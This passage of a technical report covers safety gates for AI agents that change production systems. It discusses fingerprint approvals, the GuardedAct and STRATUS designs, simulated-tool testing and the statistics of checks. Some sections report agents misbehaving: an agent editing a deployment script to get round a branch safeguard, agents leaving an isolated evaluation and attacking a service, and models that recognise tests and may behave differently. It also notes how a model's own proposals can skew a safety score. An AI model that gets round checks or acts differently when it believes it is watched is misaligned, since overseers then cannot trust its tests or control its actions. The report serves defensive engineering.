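The code was the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from knowing the rule. Models are getting better at inferring such rules, and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the bugs by code review without being given them. Some of that improvement may come from memory, because recent models could recall most of the bugs disclosed before 2025.

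AI can already write good specifications for small, clearly defined problems. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, Claude wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a benchmark. Problems like these include most of what the program must do, but a request to change a live system rarely does, and much of what matters may be known only to the people who run the system.

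When a model writes the specification as well as the proof, a person still has to check the specification. The company Succinct used Claude to formalise the proofs in a cryptography paper. Its report, *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, says this took one to two times as long as writing the paper, while experts working by hand often take ten times as long. But mistakes in the definitions made one theorem weaker than intended, and the proof checker could not detect them. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) concludes that specification and modelling are now the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Succinct's experience supports their conclusion.

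Relational verification makes the specification easier to write because "everything else stays the same" covers side effects that nobody thought of. It covers only what the model includes, and it does not help if the intended change is wrong. In the earlier online shop example, an agent might assume that every cancelled order without a payment had expired. If it wrote both the specification and the change, it could prove that it had relabelled exactly those orders and left the rest alone. Some orders that customers had cancelled before paying would still have the wrong label.

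Someone who knows the business should therefore approve the specification before the agent writes the change. The team should also test the specification on changes with known outcomes. For the shop, the team could include an order that a customer cancelled before paying and check that the specification rejects a change that labels the order "expired".

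## Checking the actions an AI agent proposes

A team can test a script, a Terraform plan or a code change and then run the same thing in production, but an AI agent's language model generates the commands again on each run. An agent that behaved well in a copy of the production environment may therefore act differently when given the same task in production.

The reconstructed Replit task, for example, went wrong in about half of its sessions, so even if a team had rehearsed it once without a problem, the next session could still have wiped the records. The team would have been much safer saving the commands from the good rehearsal and running only those.

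A team can rehearse an agent to see how it tends to behave, which helps them decide what permissions to give it. They can also check a proposed action to see what it would do, but the result is useful only if the same action then runs.

### Running exactly what was tested

A gate can enforce this with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash. A standard program such as SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same one. The gate uses it like this:

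1. The agent writes the proposed change to a file, including the target and every setting.
2. The gate tests that file and stores its fingerprint with the result, somewhere the agent cannot edit.
3. A separate program holds the production credentials. Before running the file, it calculates the fingerprint again and refuses to continue if the two differ.

Checking that a file's fingerprint still matches the approved one would prevent an agent from swapping in a different Terraform plan after the approval. This works only if the file contains everything that determines what the change does. Suppose an agent proposes a script that deletes old logs, and the script reads the folder's name from a settings file. If someone changes that name after the test, the script's fingerprint will still match, but the script will delete files from a different folder. A script that downloads the latest version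 of a tool has the same weakness. The script should therefore name the exact folder and tool version.

A fingerprint of an instruction such as "free some disk space" would be useless, because the agent could carry it out in many ways. When an agent must see the result of one step before choosing the next, it can investigate with read-only credentials and submit each change separately. If a repair needs five changes and each check takes eight seconds, the checks add 40 seconds.

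A fingerprint does not detect drift, so the gate should also record which state of the system it tested against, as Terraform does with its serial numbers.

### A short list of permitted actions

Checking is easier if the agent has to choose from a fixed list of actions. A shell command can do almost anything, and its meaning may depend on a variable that is empty on one machine and not on another. A request with just the word "restart" and the name of a service has only one meaning. With five types of action and 30 services, there are 150 combinations, not counting settings such as the size of a rate limit. A team could test many of these combinations before an outage.

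In *SENTINEL-RL*, Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild (2026) argue that free-form text is the wrong way to issue security commands, because isolating a computer or disabling an account can interrupt a company's work. In their system, the language model writes queries and explanations, while a separately trained program picks the next step from five options. Four look up evidence, and the fifth ends the investigation with a verdict. The program cannot give a verdict until at least two sources support it.

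The program runs as a separate service, so other software can inspect each proposed action before it takes effect. A log records the state of the network, the action, the time and the program's version. A person must approve any change to the infrastructure.

An agent limited to a fixed list of actions cannot make a repair that is not on the list. Adding a "run script" action would remove this limit, but also most of the protection. Even with a fixed list, the agent can choose a permitted action for the wrong service.

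### How GuardedAct scores a repair

GuardedAct combines a fixed list with a simulation. Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, designed it for outages in applications made of many small services. It treats every repair that a language model suggests as untrusted code:

1. GuardedAct collects a diagnosis of the failure, a map of which services depend on which, and recent measurements such as delays and error rates.
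2. The language model proposes a ranked list of repairs. Each one restarts a service, drains it (moves its work elsewhere), shifts traffic, limits the rate of requests or restores an earlier configuration.
3. A simulator replays the last five minutes of measurements through simple stand-ins for the services. It applies the repair and follows the effects for 60 simulated seconds.
4. GuardedAct calculates the repair's blast radius and a score called rollback confidence. It runs the repair if the score is at least 0.6 and otherwise asks a person.

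The blast radius, B, is a sum over all services within three steps of the target on the map:

B = sum of w × p

Here w is the service's traffic on a scale from 0 to 1, and p is the fraction of simulated time that the service is degraded. A service counts as degraded if its error rate rises by more than five percentage points or its 99th-percentile delay (the delay that only the slowest 1% of requests exceed) rises by more than 50%.

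Suppose a restart degrades a busy service (w = 0.9) for 12 of the 60 seconds and a quieter one (w = 0.5) for 6 seconds. B is then 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.23.

The rollback confidence, RC, combines this with how easily a team can reverse that type of action:

RC = 1 − (B ÷ Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the candidate repairs for the same incident. Cai and colleagues used 30 hand-labelled past recoveries to set the reversibility score r, which runs from 0 to 1, for each type of action. A restart has an r of 0.10, so it runs automatically if its blast radius is 30% of Bmax (RC = 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73), but a person decides if its blast radius equals Bmax (RC = 1 − 1 × 0.9 = 0.10).

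### Why the score can mislead

Bmax comes from the current incident, so the score shows only how a repair compares with the other suggestions. Suppose the language model proposes only one repair, a restart that would briefly slow one quiet service, with a B of 0.01. With no other candidates to compare against, the restart counts as the worst, so it scores 0.10 and GuardedAct holds it.

Suppose that in another incident the model proposes two dangerous restarts, with blast radii (B) of 6 and 1.8. The second restart's B is 30% of the maximum, so it scores 0.73 and runs, although its blast radius is 180 times that of the harmless restart. One reckless suggestion makes every other suggestion look safer, so the language model that the gate is supposed to check can affect the scores through what it puts on the list.

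The formula also treats some actions very leniently. The worst candidate always scores exactly r, which gives these limits at the 0.6 threshold:

| Action | r, which is also its lowest possible score | Runs automatically if B is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | 0.10 | 44% of Bmax |
| Drain | 0.20 | 50% of Bmax |
| Shift traffic | 0.30 | 57% of Bmax |
| Limit requests | 0.45 | 73% of Bmax |
| Restore an earlier configuration | 0.90 | Any value |

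GuardedAct never requires human approval before restoring an earlier configuration, even if every service fails in the simulation. Engineers can usually reverse such a change, but customers would have an outage until then.

A team could fix much of this by dividing B by a constant, such as the largest blast radius it would accept for an irreversible action. With a constant of 1, the harmless restart would score 0.99 and run, while the restart with a B of 1.8 would score −0.62 and go to a person. Restoring a configuration would need approval once B exceeded 4. GuardedAct already labels each repair as low, medium or high risk by comparing it with 50 past incidents, but the gate's formula doesn't use the label.

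### GuardedAct's results

Cai and colleagues tested GuardedAct on one application, a demonstration social network running in 30 Kubernetes pods (small groups of containers). They introduced five faults: an overloaded processor, a slow service, a memory leak, an invalid rate limit and an unreliable network link. They repeated each fault 100 times, for 500 trials in total, and compared GuardedAct with three simpler methods.

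| Measure | Language model acts directly | Fixed rules | Fixed list of actions, no simulation | GuardedAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recovered within five minutes | 64.0% | 66.0% | 78.0% | 87.4% |
| Collateral damage (healthy services that the repair degraded) | 25.6% | 19.8% | 14.2% | 5.2% |
| Average recovery time | 59.6 s | 60.0 s | 52.6 s | 61.4 s |
| Actions sent to a person | 0% | 0% | 0% | 35% |

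The fixed list accounts for 11.4 percentage points of the 20.4-point fall in collateral damage and 14 points of the 23.4-point rise in recovery, more than half of each. A team that cannot build a simulator could still get much of the benefit from the list.

The simulation added an average of 8.2 seconds per action, which is short for most outages. The recovery times are hard to interpret because the paper does not report who reviewed the escalated 35% or how long they took. An average recovery of 61.4 seconds leaves little time for a person to read an alert and decide, so a real team would probably recover more slowly.

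Two of the experiments are also hard to reconcile. In one, removing the rollback-confidence gate reduced recovery by 14 to 20 percentage points because risky repairs caused further failures. In the other, lowering the gate's threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 let more repairs through and raised recovery from 65% to 94%.

Removing the gate should have the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.10, because no repair can score less than that. Recovery would have to rise to 94% at a threshold of 0.3 and then drop to roughly 70% at 0.10. The only extra repairs allowed by lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.10 are restarts and drains with a blast radius close to the maximum. Those might be destructive enough to explain the drop, but the paper has no results between the two settings. A team should therefore measure the threshold's effect on its own system before relying on it.

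The simulator's stand-ins reproduce recent measurements instead of running the real software, so they are less faithful than Crescent's emulated devices. They would miss a bug that appears only when a service restarts. Cai and colleagues also warn that GuardedAct can automatically run a repair on the wrong service if the diagnosis is mistaken and the repair looks harmless in the simulation.

### Undoing a repair that makes things worse

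STRATUS (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) instead tries a repair on the live system and undoes it if the system gets worse. Its four agents respectively detect a failure, diagnose it, repair it and undo unsuccessful repairs. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access.

STRATUS measures the system's condition with a severity score, a weighted sum of active alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If each has a weight of 1, a system with ten alerts, three broken guarantees and two unhealthy machines scores 15. A repair then goes through these steps:

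1. The repair agent records the current state and severity.
2. It carries out a sequence of commands.
3. If the severity is no higher than before, STRATUS keeps the result. If it is higher, or the system has crashed, the undo agent restores the recorded state.

In one of the paper's examples, the agent stops a service, installs a faulty version and starts it again. Severity rises from 15 to 24 and then 30, so STRATUS undoes the repair, which brings severity back to 15. In another example, the agent moves work off a failing machine. Severity rises from 12 to 18 but ends at 9, so STRATUS keeps the change.

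Chen and colleagues prove that the severity between repairs never exceeds its starting value. The argument is that every repair either ends at the same severity or lower, or goes back to where it began. The proof depends on three conditions:

- **A single writer.** Only one agent can change the system at a time.
- **Faithful undo.** The undo restores the earlier state exactly.
- **Bounded risk.** A repair can contain at most 20 commands, which limits how much can go wrong before the next check.

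The lock that enforces the first condition applies only to STRATUS's own agents, so an engineer or an automatic scaling program could still change the system during a repair, and the undo might then erase their changes. A sudden increase in traffic could also raise the severity and make STRATUS undo a good repair.

To meet the second condition, STRATUS records its actions and the earlier state of each resource, and undoes the actions in order. It rejects any action it cannot undo, or replaces it with one it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it. This rule would have saved the PocketOS volume. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fully undoing a repair is still difficult when it affects an application's own data or an outside service.

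The proof also doesn't cover what happens during a repair. In the example with the faulty version, severity doubled before the undo, which would have affected customers. The proof also doesn't cover harm that raises no alert. If a repair silently corrupted old invoices, the severity would not change, and STRATUS would keep the result.

With the older model GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems (69.2%) in a test suite called AIOpsLab. The next best agent using the same model solved 46.2%. The ability to undo made most of the difference:

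| Version of STRATUS | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 |
| Several attempts without undo | 3 of 13 |
| Several attempts with undo | 9 of 13 |

With repeated attempts, STRATUS took an average of 13.5 minutes per problem, compared with just over a minute for the version with one attempt.

On a second suite, ITBench, STRATUS solved nine of 18 problems, but this result is weaker evidence of how it would handle real outages. In eight of the problems, the artificial fault disappeared when the agent restarted the affected pods, because the program that injected the fault did not recognise the new ones. A wrong setting or a broken disk in production would remain after a restart. Before trusting a success in a test environment, a team should check whether the same repair would work on a fault that persists.

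Few agents have permission to make such repairs. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) examined 22 systems that use language models to help run online services. Fourteen only advise people, six only read data, and two can change the system within strict limits. No controlled comparison shows that either of those two improves results in production.

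GuardedAct and STRATUS would work well together, since GuardedAct's simulation can stop a bad repair before customers notice it and STRATUS's undo can limit the damage from one the simulation missed.

### Letting a language model play the tools

A team deciding whether to give an agent certain permissions may want to see how it behaves in hundreds of situations, but building a realistic test environment for each one is slow. In 2023, Ruan and colleagues introduced ToolEmu, which uses a language model to simulate the tools. When the agent sends a request to a bank or an email program, GPT-4 generates a plausible response, and another model judges whether the agent did anything harmful.

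ToolEmu has 144 test cases covering 36 sets of tools. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) explains that the user's instructions in these cases are harmless but incomplete, so the agent has to notice what is missing before it acts. In its adversarial mode, the emulator sets up situations in which the agent is likely to fail.

According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a ToolEmu test takes about 15 minutes, compared with about eight hours for a real sandbox. Human reviewers judged 68.8% of the failures it found to be real risks. The remaining 31.2%, which the paper calls a false positive rate, is the share of ToolEmu's alarms that were false, not the share of harmless actions that trigger an alarm.

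Later systems are more consistent or closer to real use:

- *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) generates its own test scenarios and keeps a record of the simulated environment, which the tools update and use for their responses. If an agent deletes a file, the file can stay deleted.
- *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) gives every model the same tools for a task and lets each request appear to succeed. This measures whether an agent is willing to take a harmful action, but not whether the action would work.
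- SafeToolBench, which the *Taxonomy* paper also covers, tests whether a checker can spot a harmful plan before any tool runs. Its developers' own checker caught 83% of them.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tests a new model on real conversations instead of invented scenarios. OpenAI takes past conversations with an older model, removes that model's last response and has the new model respond instead. After the release, OpenAI can compare the rate of bad behaviour it predicted from these responses with the actual rate.

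OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff. A language model simulated the tools and could run code in a reconstructed workspace. Monitoring software flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of GPT-6 Astra's tasks and 73 of its predecessor's. One of the 34 shows that a safeguard offers little protection if the agent can edit the file that contains it. A user asked Astra to deploy an emergency change from an unreviewed branch. The deployment script allowed deployments only from the main branch, so Astra edited the script to make an exception.

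OpenAI also measured how realistic the simulation was by showing another model the original session and the simulated one and asking which was real. The model chose the simulated session 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it could not tell them apart.

Simulated tools also keep the agent's requests away from real services. By contrast, the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had left a supposedly isolated evaluation (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

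The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping two sandboxes, one to test whether an agent attempts unsafe actions and one to test whether someone can induce it to bypass its restrictions. Neither sandbox replaces checking the actions the agent proposes.

### Agents that recognise a test

Tests of an agent's behaviour are also less informative if the agent can recognise them. The agent may look safer than it is because it behaves well when it expects to be judged, or more dangerous because it takes risks when it believes nothing real is at stake.

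Current models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of both. The models' AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real session, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Among the commercial models, the newest from each company did best. The researchers treat these figures as an upper limit on what models notice, because an agent at work may never consider whether it is being tested.

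Some agents mention unprompted that they may be in a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor and 0.76% in the original sessions. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found such reasoning in 41.1% of its samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. It concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in these tests were not substantial evidence either way. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

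In October 2025, Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests for Claude Haiku 4.5. The company explained that the model had often recognised the scenarios and that the results probably did not represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025).

According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), the evidence is mixed on whether recognising a test changes what a model does. One study of openly available models found only a limited effect when the models wrote that they were being tested. In another, by Schoen and colleagues, such reasoning made models less likely to take covert actions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests by altering its internal activity. In some cases, this made the model more likely to misbehave.

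A model's written reasoning also doesn't always show when awareness of testing has changed its behavior. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research suggesting that models can behave more safely after learning about evaluations in training, even if they never mention being tested.

The UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra illustrate the opposite problem. The institute gave Astra difficult security exercises in which other language models simulated all the tools. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra took malicious actions outside the scope of the exercise, such as trying to add harmful code to an open-source project. When the instructions prohibited internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. But Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If Astra attacks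 only targets it identifies as fake, the results are much weaker evidence that it would attack a real one.

Good behaviour in a test may not be evidence of safety if the agent recognised the test. Suppose an agent does no harm in 1,000 tests. By the earlier rule of 3 ÷ n, its rate of harm is probably below 0.3%. In the worst case, the agent behaved well in the tests it recognised only because it recognised them. If it recognised 506, only the other 494 count, and the limit rises to 0.6%. If it recognised 800, the limit is 1.5%. The team cannot know the true number, because an agent may recognise a test without writing that down.

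*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes limiting claims about an agent to the conditions in which it was tested. A team might report, for example, that an agent respected its limits in simulated database repairs without claiming that it will do so in production.

A check on a specific command is less vulnerable, because a command that deletes a table will also delete it in a good copy, whatever the agent believes. The exception is a script that behaves differently depending on where it runs. An agent could write one without intending to deceive, such as a script that skips a cleanup step when the machine's name contains "test". The gate would then approve the script even though its most dangerous line had never run. To reduce this risk, the team can give the sandbox the same machine names and settings as production and reject any script containing a deletion or permission change that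 did not run during the test.

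## What a passed check establishes

A passed check lowers the probability that a change is harmful, but rarely to zero. The remaining risk depends on how good the check is and how risky the change was to begin with.

### From a pass to a probability

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 changes and 5% of them are harmful. The check has a catch rate of 0.8 and a false alarm rate of 0.1, so it sorts the changes like this:

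| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Stopped | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| Passed | 10 | 855 | 865 |

Of the 865 changes that pass, 10 are harmful, or about 1.2%. With p for the share of proposed changes that are harmful, s for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate, the probability that a passed change is harmful is

p × (1 − s) ÷ [p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

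Now suppose that all 50 harmful changes have a fault that the check cannot detect. A syntax checker, for example, cannot detect a wrong value in a correctly written setting. All 50 pass, along with the same 855 harmless changes, so about 5.5% of the changes that pass are harmful (50 ÷ 905). This is slightly worse than the 5% before the check, because the check removed 95 harmless changes and no harmful ones. If the false alarms are random, the check will also stop about five of the harmful changes by chance, and the figure will stay at 5%.

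Most checks fall between these two cases. A team might measure a catch rate of 0.8 on the kinds of fault it knows about, while 30% of the harmful changes in production have other kinds of fault that the check never detects. The real catch rate is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. Of the 50 harmful changes, 22 pass, and the risk after a pass is 2.5%, twice what the team believes.

The risk that remains after a change passes depends on the starting risk as well as the check. If 30% of another agent's changes are harmful, the original check (s = 0.8) lets through 60 harmful and 630 harmless changes in every thousand, so 8.7% of those that pass are harmful. A change from this agent that has passed the check is riskier than an unchecked change from the first agent.

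A pass also means less if the agent can keep trying, because some checks, such as review by a language model, can give different answers to the same question. If each review has an independent 80% chance of catching a harmful change, an agent that resubmits the change unaltered will get it through within five attempts 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). The gate should therefore keep a record of what it has rejected and send repeat submissions to a person.

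### When two checks miss the same fault

How much a second check helps depends on whether it misses the same harmful changes as the first. If each check catches 80% of harmful changes and they fail independently, only 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% get past both. If they miss exactly the same changes, 20% get past, the same as with one check.

The second check also raises false alarms. If these are independent of the first check's false alarms, only 81% of harmless changes pass both checks. If the checks share a blind spot, 10 harmful changes and about 770 harmless ones pass both. The risk that a change that passed both checks is harmful is then 1.3%, slightly higher than after one check.

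To find out which case applies, a team should test the second check on harmful changes that the first one missed. The second check's catch rate on all harmful changes is not enough to tell.

Software engineers once hoped that versions of a program written by separate teams would fail independently, so that voting on their outputs would correct errors. An experiment by Knight and Leveson found that the versions often failed on the same inputs. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea on programs written by twelve language models for 224 problems. Voting among five programs raised the average share of fully correct solutions from 0.88 to 0.91. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and the figure fell below 30% when one model had written all the programs.

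The same problem affects language models that review each other's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models make similar mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. A team that replaces both of its reviewing models with more accurate ones may therefore improve each review but make the two reviews less independent.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes a small experiment with 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code and text that one model had written. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by a strong model from another developer found 56.7%. Two reviews by the strong model did almost as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant, so the improvement may have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining two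 models. A cheaper model from a third developer was no better than the original one. Even the best pair missed over 40% of the errors, so agreement between two models is a weak reason to allow a high-risk change.

Checks that work in different ways are more likely to miss different errors. For example, a rule that blocks every deletion of a production disk does not depend on any model's judgment. But different checks can still make the same mistake if they share an input. If a disk has the wrong label, a rule and a simulator that both read the label will both be wrong.

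### How much a clean record proves

A team whose runs have all succeeded can still estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With a failure rate of 1%, 300 runs would all succeed only 4.9% of the time. A team that sees 300 successful runs and no failures can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%.

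The earlier limit of 3 ÷ n is known as the "rule of three". It comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the failure rate p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes 30,000. If one of the runs fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, or 1.6% for 300 runs.

Doctors use the rule in the same way. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications from new operations, but only when they have more than 30 cases.

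The result is an upper limit, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) illustrates the difference with a new dye for medical scans. None of the first 167 patients had a serious reaction, so the rule gives a limit of 1.8%. The old dye caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. When the researchers combined the new results with a prior assumption that the two dyes were about equally risky, they estimated a rate of 0.022% for the new one.

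Treating the limit as an estimate can even be the less cautious choice. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme for rare genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Using the rule's limit as the test's false positive rate gave her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder, while using the best estimate, which was lower, gave 5.3%. Similarly, if a gate has never raised a false alarm and a team assumes the highest plausible false alarm rate, the team will take the gate's first alarm less seriously than it should.

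The rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble production. Running the same script 300 times on the same snapshot gives an amount of evidence closer to that of one run than of 300. If a team runs each of 10 scenarios 30 times and each scenario's result never changes between repeats, it has 10 independent runs, and the limit is 26%.

Suppose the 300 runs are independent but all took place under normal load, while 10% of production runs happen during the month-end rush. The clean record limits the failure rate to 1% under normal load but sets no limit for the rush. If the change always failed during the rush, the overall rate could be as high as 10.9% (0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 100%). More runs under normal load would barely lower this figure, so the team has to test the change under month-end load or stop it from running then.

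A gate's own record has the same limitation. A catch rate measured on engineers' changes may not apply to an agent's changes, because the agent may make different mistakes. Bilal and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey, where a proven network verifier can justify a gate but does not show that an AI agent has used it successfully.

### Rare events, slow harm and combined changes

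A fault that affects one run in 10,000 has a 3% chance of appearing in 300 runs. If production runs the changed code 50,000 times a day, the fault will appear about five times on the first day. Creating the rare condition on purpose, for example by filling the disk or cutting a connection halfway through a write, usually finds such faults faster than random testing.

Some harm appears only after the test ends. Suppose a change makes a server with 2 gigabytes of spare memory lose 10 megabytes a minute. The server will fail after about 200 minutes. A 60-second simulation like GuardedAct's would show a loss of 10 megabytes, which looks like ordinary variation.

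A staged rollout can also miss harm that appears late. Azure Front Door is a Microsoft service that routes internet traffic to many companies' applications. On October 29, 2025, a faulty configuration spread through it worldwide in stages and passed the health checks at each stage. Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla (2025) explain in *Azure Front Door* that the servers crashed later, during a background cleanup of old configurations. By then, the completed rollout had also replaced the "last known good" configuration, the copy Microsoft kept for automatic rollback.

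Microsoft now makes the servers finish processing a configuration before the rollout continues, and says it can detect such faults within 10 seconds at each stage. Other teams can do the same by listing the background tasks that a change will trigger and ending the test only after they all finish. They should also keep an older configuration for rollback until the new one has run for a while.

Changes can also be safe separately but harmful together. Suppose a service is running at 60% of its capacity. One change makes each request take 50% longer, and another makes clients send 50% more requests. Either change alone raises the load to 90% of capacity, but together they raise it to 135%.

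Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar incident on September 30, 2026. An earlier change had made a shared control service slower at handling configuration requests. Then a temporary pause on operating system updates expired, and many network gateways restarted within a short period and requested their configurations from that service. The slowdown and the surge in requests together overwhelmed it, and customers in more than 30 regions had problems over almost six hours.

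Nobody can test every combination of changes, since a hundred changes form 4,950 pairs and even more groups of three. A team can instead keep a list of recent changes and the resources each one uses, and test changes together when they share a service. It should also test against the current state of production, including temporary restrictions that are about to end.

### When the check itself is faulty

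A gate is software and can have bugs. On October 4, 2021, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp went offline for about six hours. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages capacity on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres.

During routine maintenance, a command meant to measure available capacity took down every connection in Facebook's backbone network. Facebook had a tool that audited such commands to prevent this kind of mistake, but a bug kept the tool from stopping this one.

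The data centres were now cut off from each other, and Facebook's name servers, which tell other computers where to find its sites, could no longer reach them. The name servers were still running, but they were designed to withdraw their own addresses from the internet in that situation, so nobody outside could find them. According to Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?*, news reports described employees who could not log in to internal tools and engineers who could not get into the buildings to fix the problem.

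Facebook did not describe the bug, and told Communications of the ACM that it had nothing to add. Which safeguard would have worked depends on how the tool failed. If it crashed or never ran, a gate that required explicit approval before each command would have prevented the outage. If it examined the command and wrongly approved it, that gate would not have helped, but a separate limit could have prevented the outage, such as a rule in the routers' management software that no command may disconnect more than a few of them at once.

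A team can look for both kinds of fault by regularly sending the gate a change it must reject, with the final execution step disabled. The team should also switch the check off during a test and confirm that the gate then rejects every change.

#### CrowdStrike's faulty update

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that runs deep inside Windows, where an error can crash the whole computer. On July 19, 2024, an update to Falcon crashed about 8.5 million machines (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, *Making Deployments Safe at Meta*, 2026). Airlines grounded flights, and the crashes disrupted hospitals on several continents.

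The update contained new patterns for Falcon to look for, not new software. CrowdStrike sends out such patterns often so that Falcon can recognise new attacks. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), a definitions file specified 21 input values for this type of pattern, but Falcon's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm as long as every pattern had a wildcard, which matches anything, for the 21st value, because Falcon then never needed to read it. One pattern in the July update required a specific 21st value, so Falcon tried to read past the end of the list of 20 and crashed Windows.

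CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) gives three reasons why the company released the update: the testing in March, its trust in the program that validates updates, and the success of earlier releases. None of these could have revealed the fault:

| Evidence that the update was safe | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|
| Automated tests with 12 fixed cases | Every case had a wildcard for the 21st value |
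| A stress test in March | The test pattern matched any value |
| Four earlier releases without trouble | They also had wildcards for the 21st value |
| Approval by the validator | It assumed that Falcon would supply 21 values |

If four checks each missed 20% of faults independently, only 0.16% of faults would get past all of them. These checks were not independent, because the first three could not detect the same kind of fault and the fourth relied on the incorrect definition that had caused the problem. The four earlier releases were also weak evidence. Even if they had been typical of later ones, four successes in a row would support only the conclusion that the failure rate was below about 53%.

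CrowdStrike released new versions of its Falcon software in stages, starting with its own computers, but sent these pattern updates to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows machines were back online.

CrowdStrike has since corrected the mismatch and added a test with a specific value in every field. It also made Falcon check the length of the list before reading it. This check is the most general measure because it prevents the crash even if the validator approves another faulty update. The company now also tests every new pattern and releases it in stages.

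#### A check that prolonged an outage

False alarms can cause damage when software acts on them automatically. On September 29, 2026, a deployment cleared the stored data of an internal service behind Microsoft's AI products in Sweden. Requests to another service rose to about 20 times their normal level and used up its network connections. An automatic check tested whether each copy of that service could connect to the database. The database was healthy, but the copies had no free connections, so they failed the check and the system restarted them.

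Each restart left fewer copies to handle the requests, which overloaded the rest. For hours, engineers tried adding more copies and memory without success. The service began to recover once they changed the check so it no longer depended on the database connection. A gate that can restart or undo things should therefore have a limit on how many it can act on at once.

### Measuring a gate with planted faults

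To use the formulas above, a team needs a catch rate and a false alarm rate for its own gate. The quickest way to estimate the catch rate is to plant faults in otherwise good changes and count how many the gate stops. If it stops 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 66% to 90%. If it stops 160 of 200, the estimate is the same, but the interval narrows to between 74% and 85%.

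*SRE-Marathon* (2026), a test for AI agents that maintain online services, catalogues 700 such faults. In one, a new price check reads only the whole-number part of a price, so the shop rejects every valid price below one dollar. In another, the code looks for a setting under a new name while the deployment still supplies it under the old name. To confirm that each fault works, the test's developers compare the five minutes before the change with the five minutes after it. Faults that take hours to cause visible harm would be hard to confirm this way, so the catalogue probably contains few of them.

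The mix of planted faults can also distort the measured catch rate. Suppose a gate catches 95% of configuration errors and 20% of errors that corrupt data. If 80% of the planted faults are configuration errors, the measured catch rate is 80%. If configuration errors make up 40% of the harmful changes in production, the catch rate there is 50%. Reporting a separate rate for each kind of fault avoids this problem, as long as the team knows which kinds occur.

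A gate may also reject a bad change for the wrong reason. If it rejects a faulty change only because the file is unusually long, it will pass the same fault in a shorter file. Zhao and colleagues cite a test of failure diagnosis in which 76.0% of the answers named the correct service, but only 20.7% identified the complete set of root causes. The team should therefore record why the gate rejected each planted fault.

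### Replaying past incidents

A team can replay real incidents, which are messier than planted faults, to see whether the gate would have stopped them. Meta does this for the health checks that monitor each change as it spreads through production. Before engineers alter a check, they can run the new version on 30 days of stored minute-by-minute measurements. The tool shows how many past incidents the new version would have caught and how many false alarms it would have raised.

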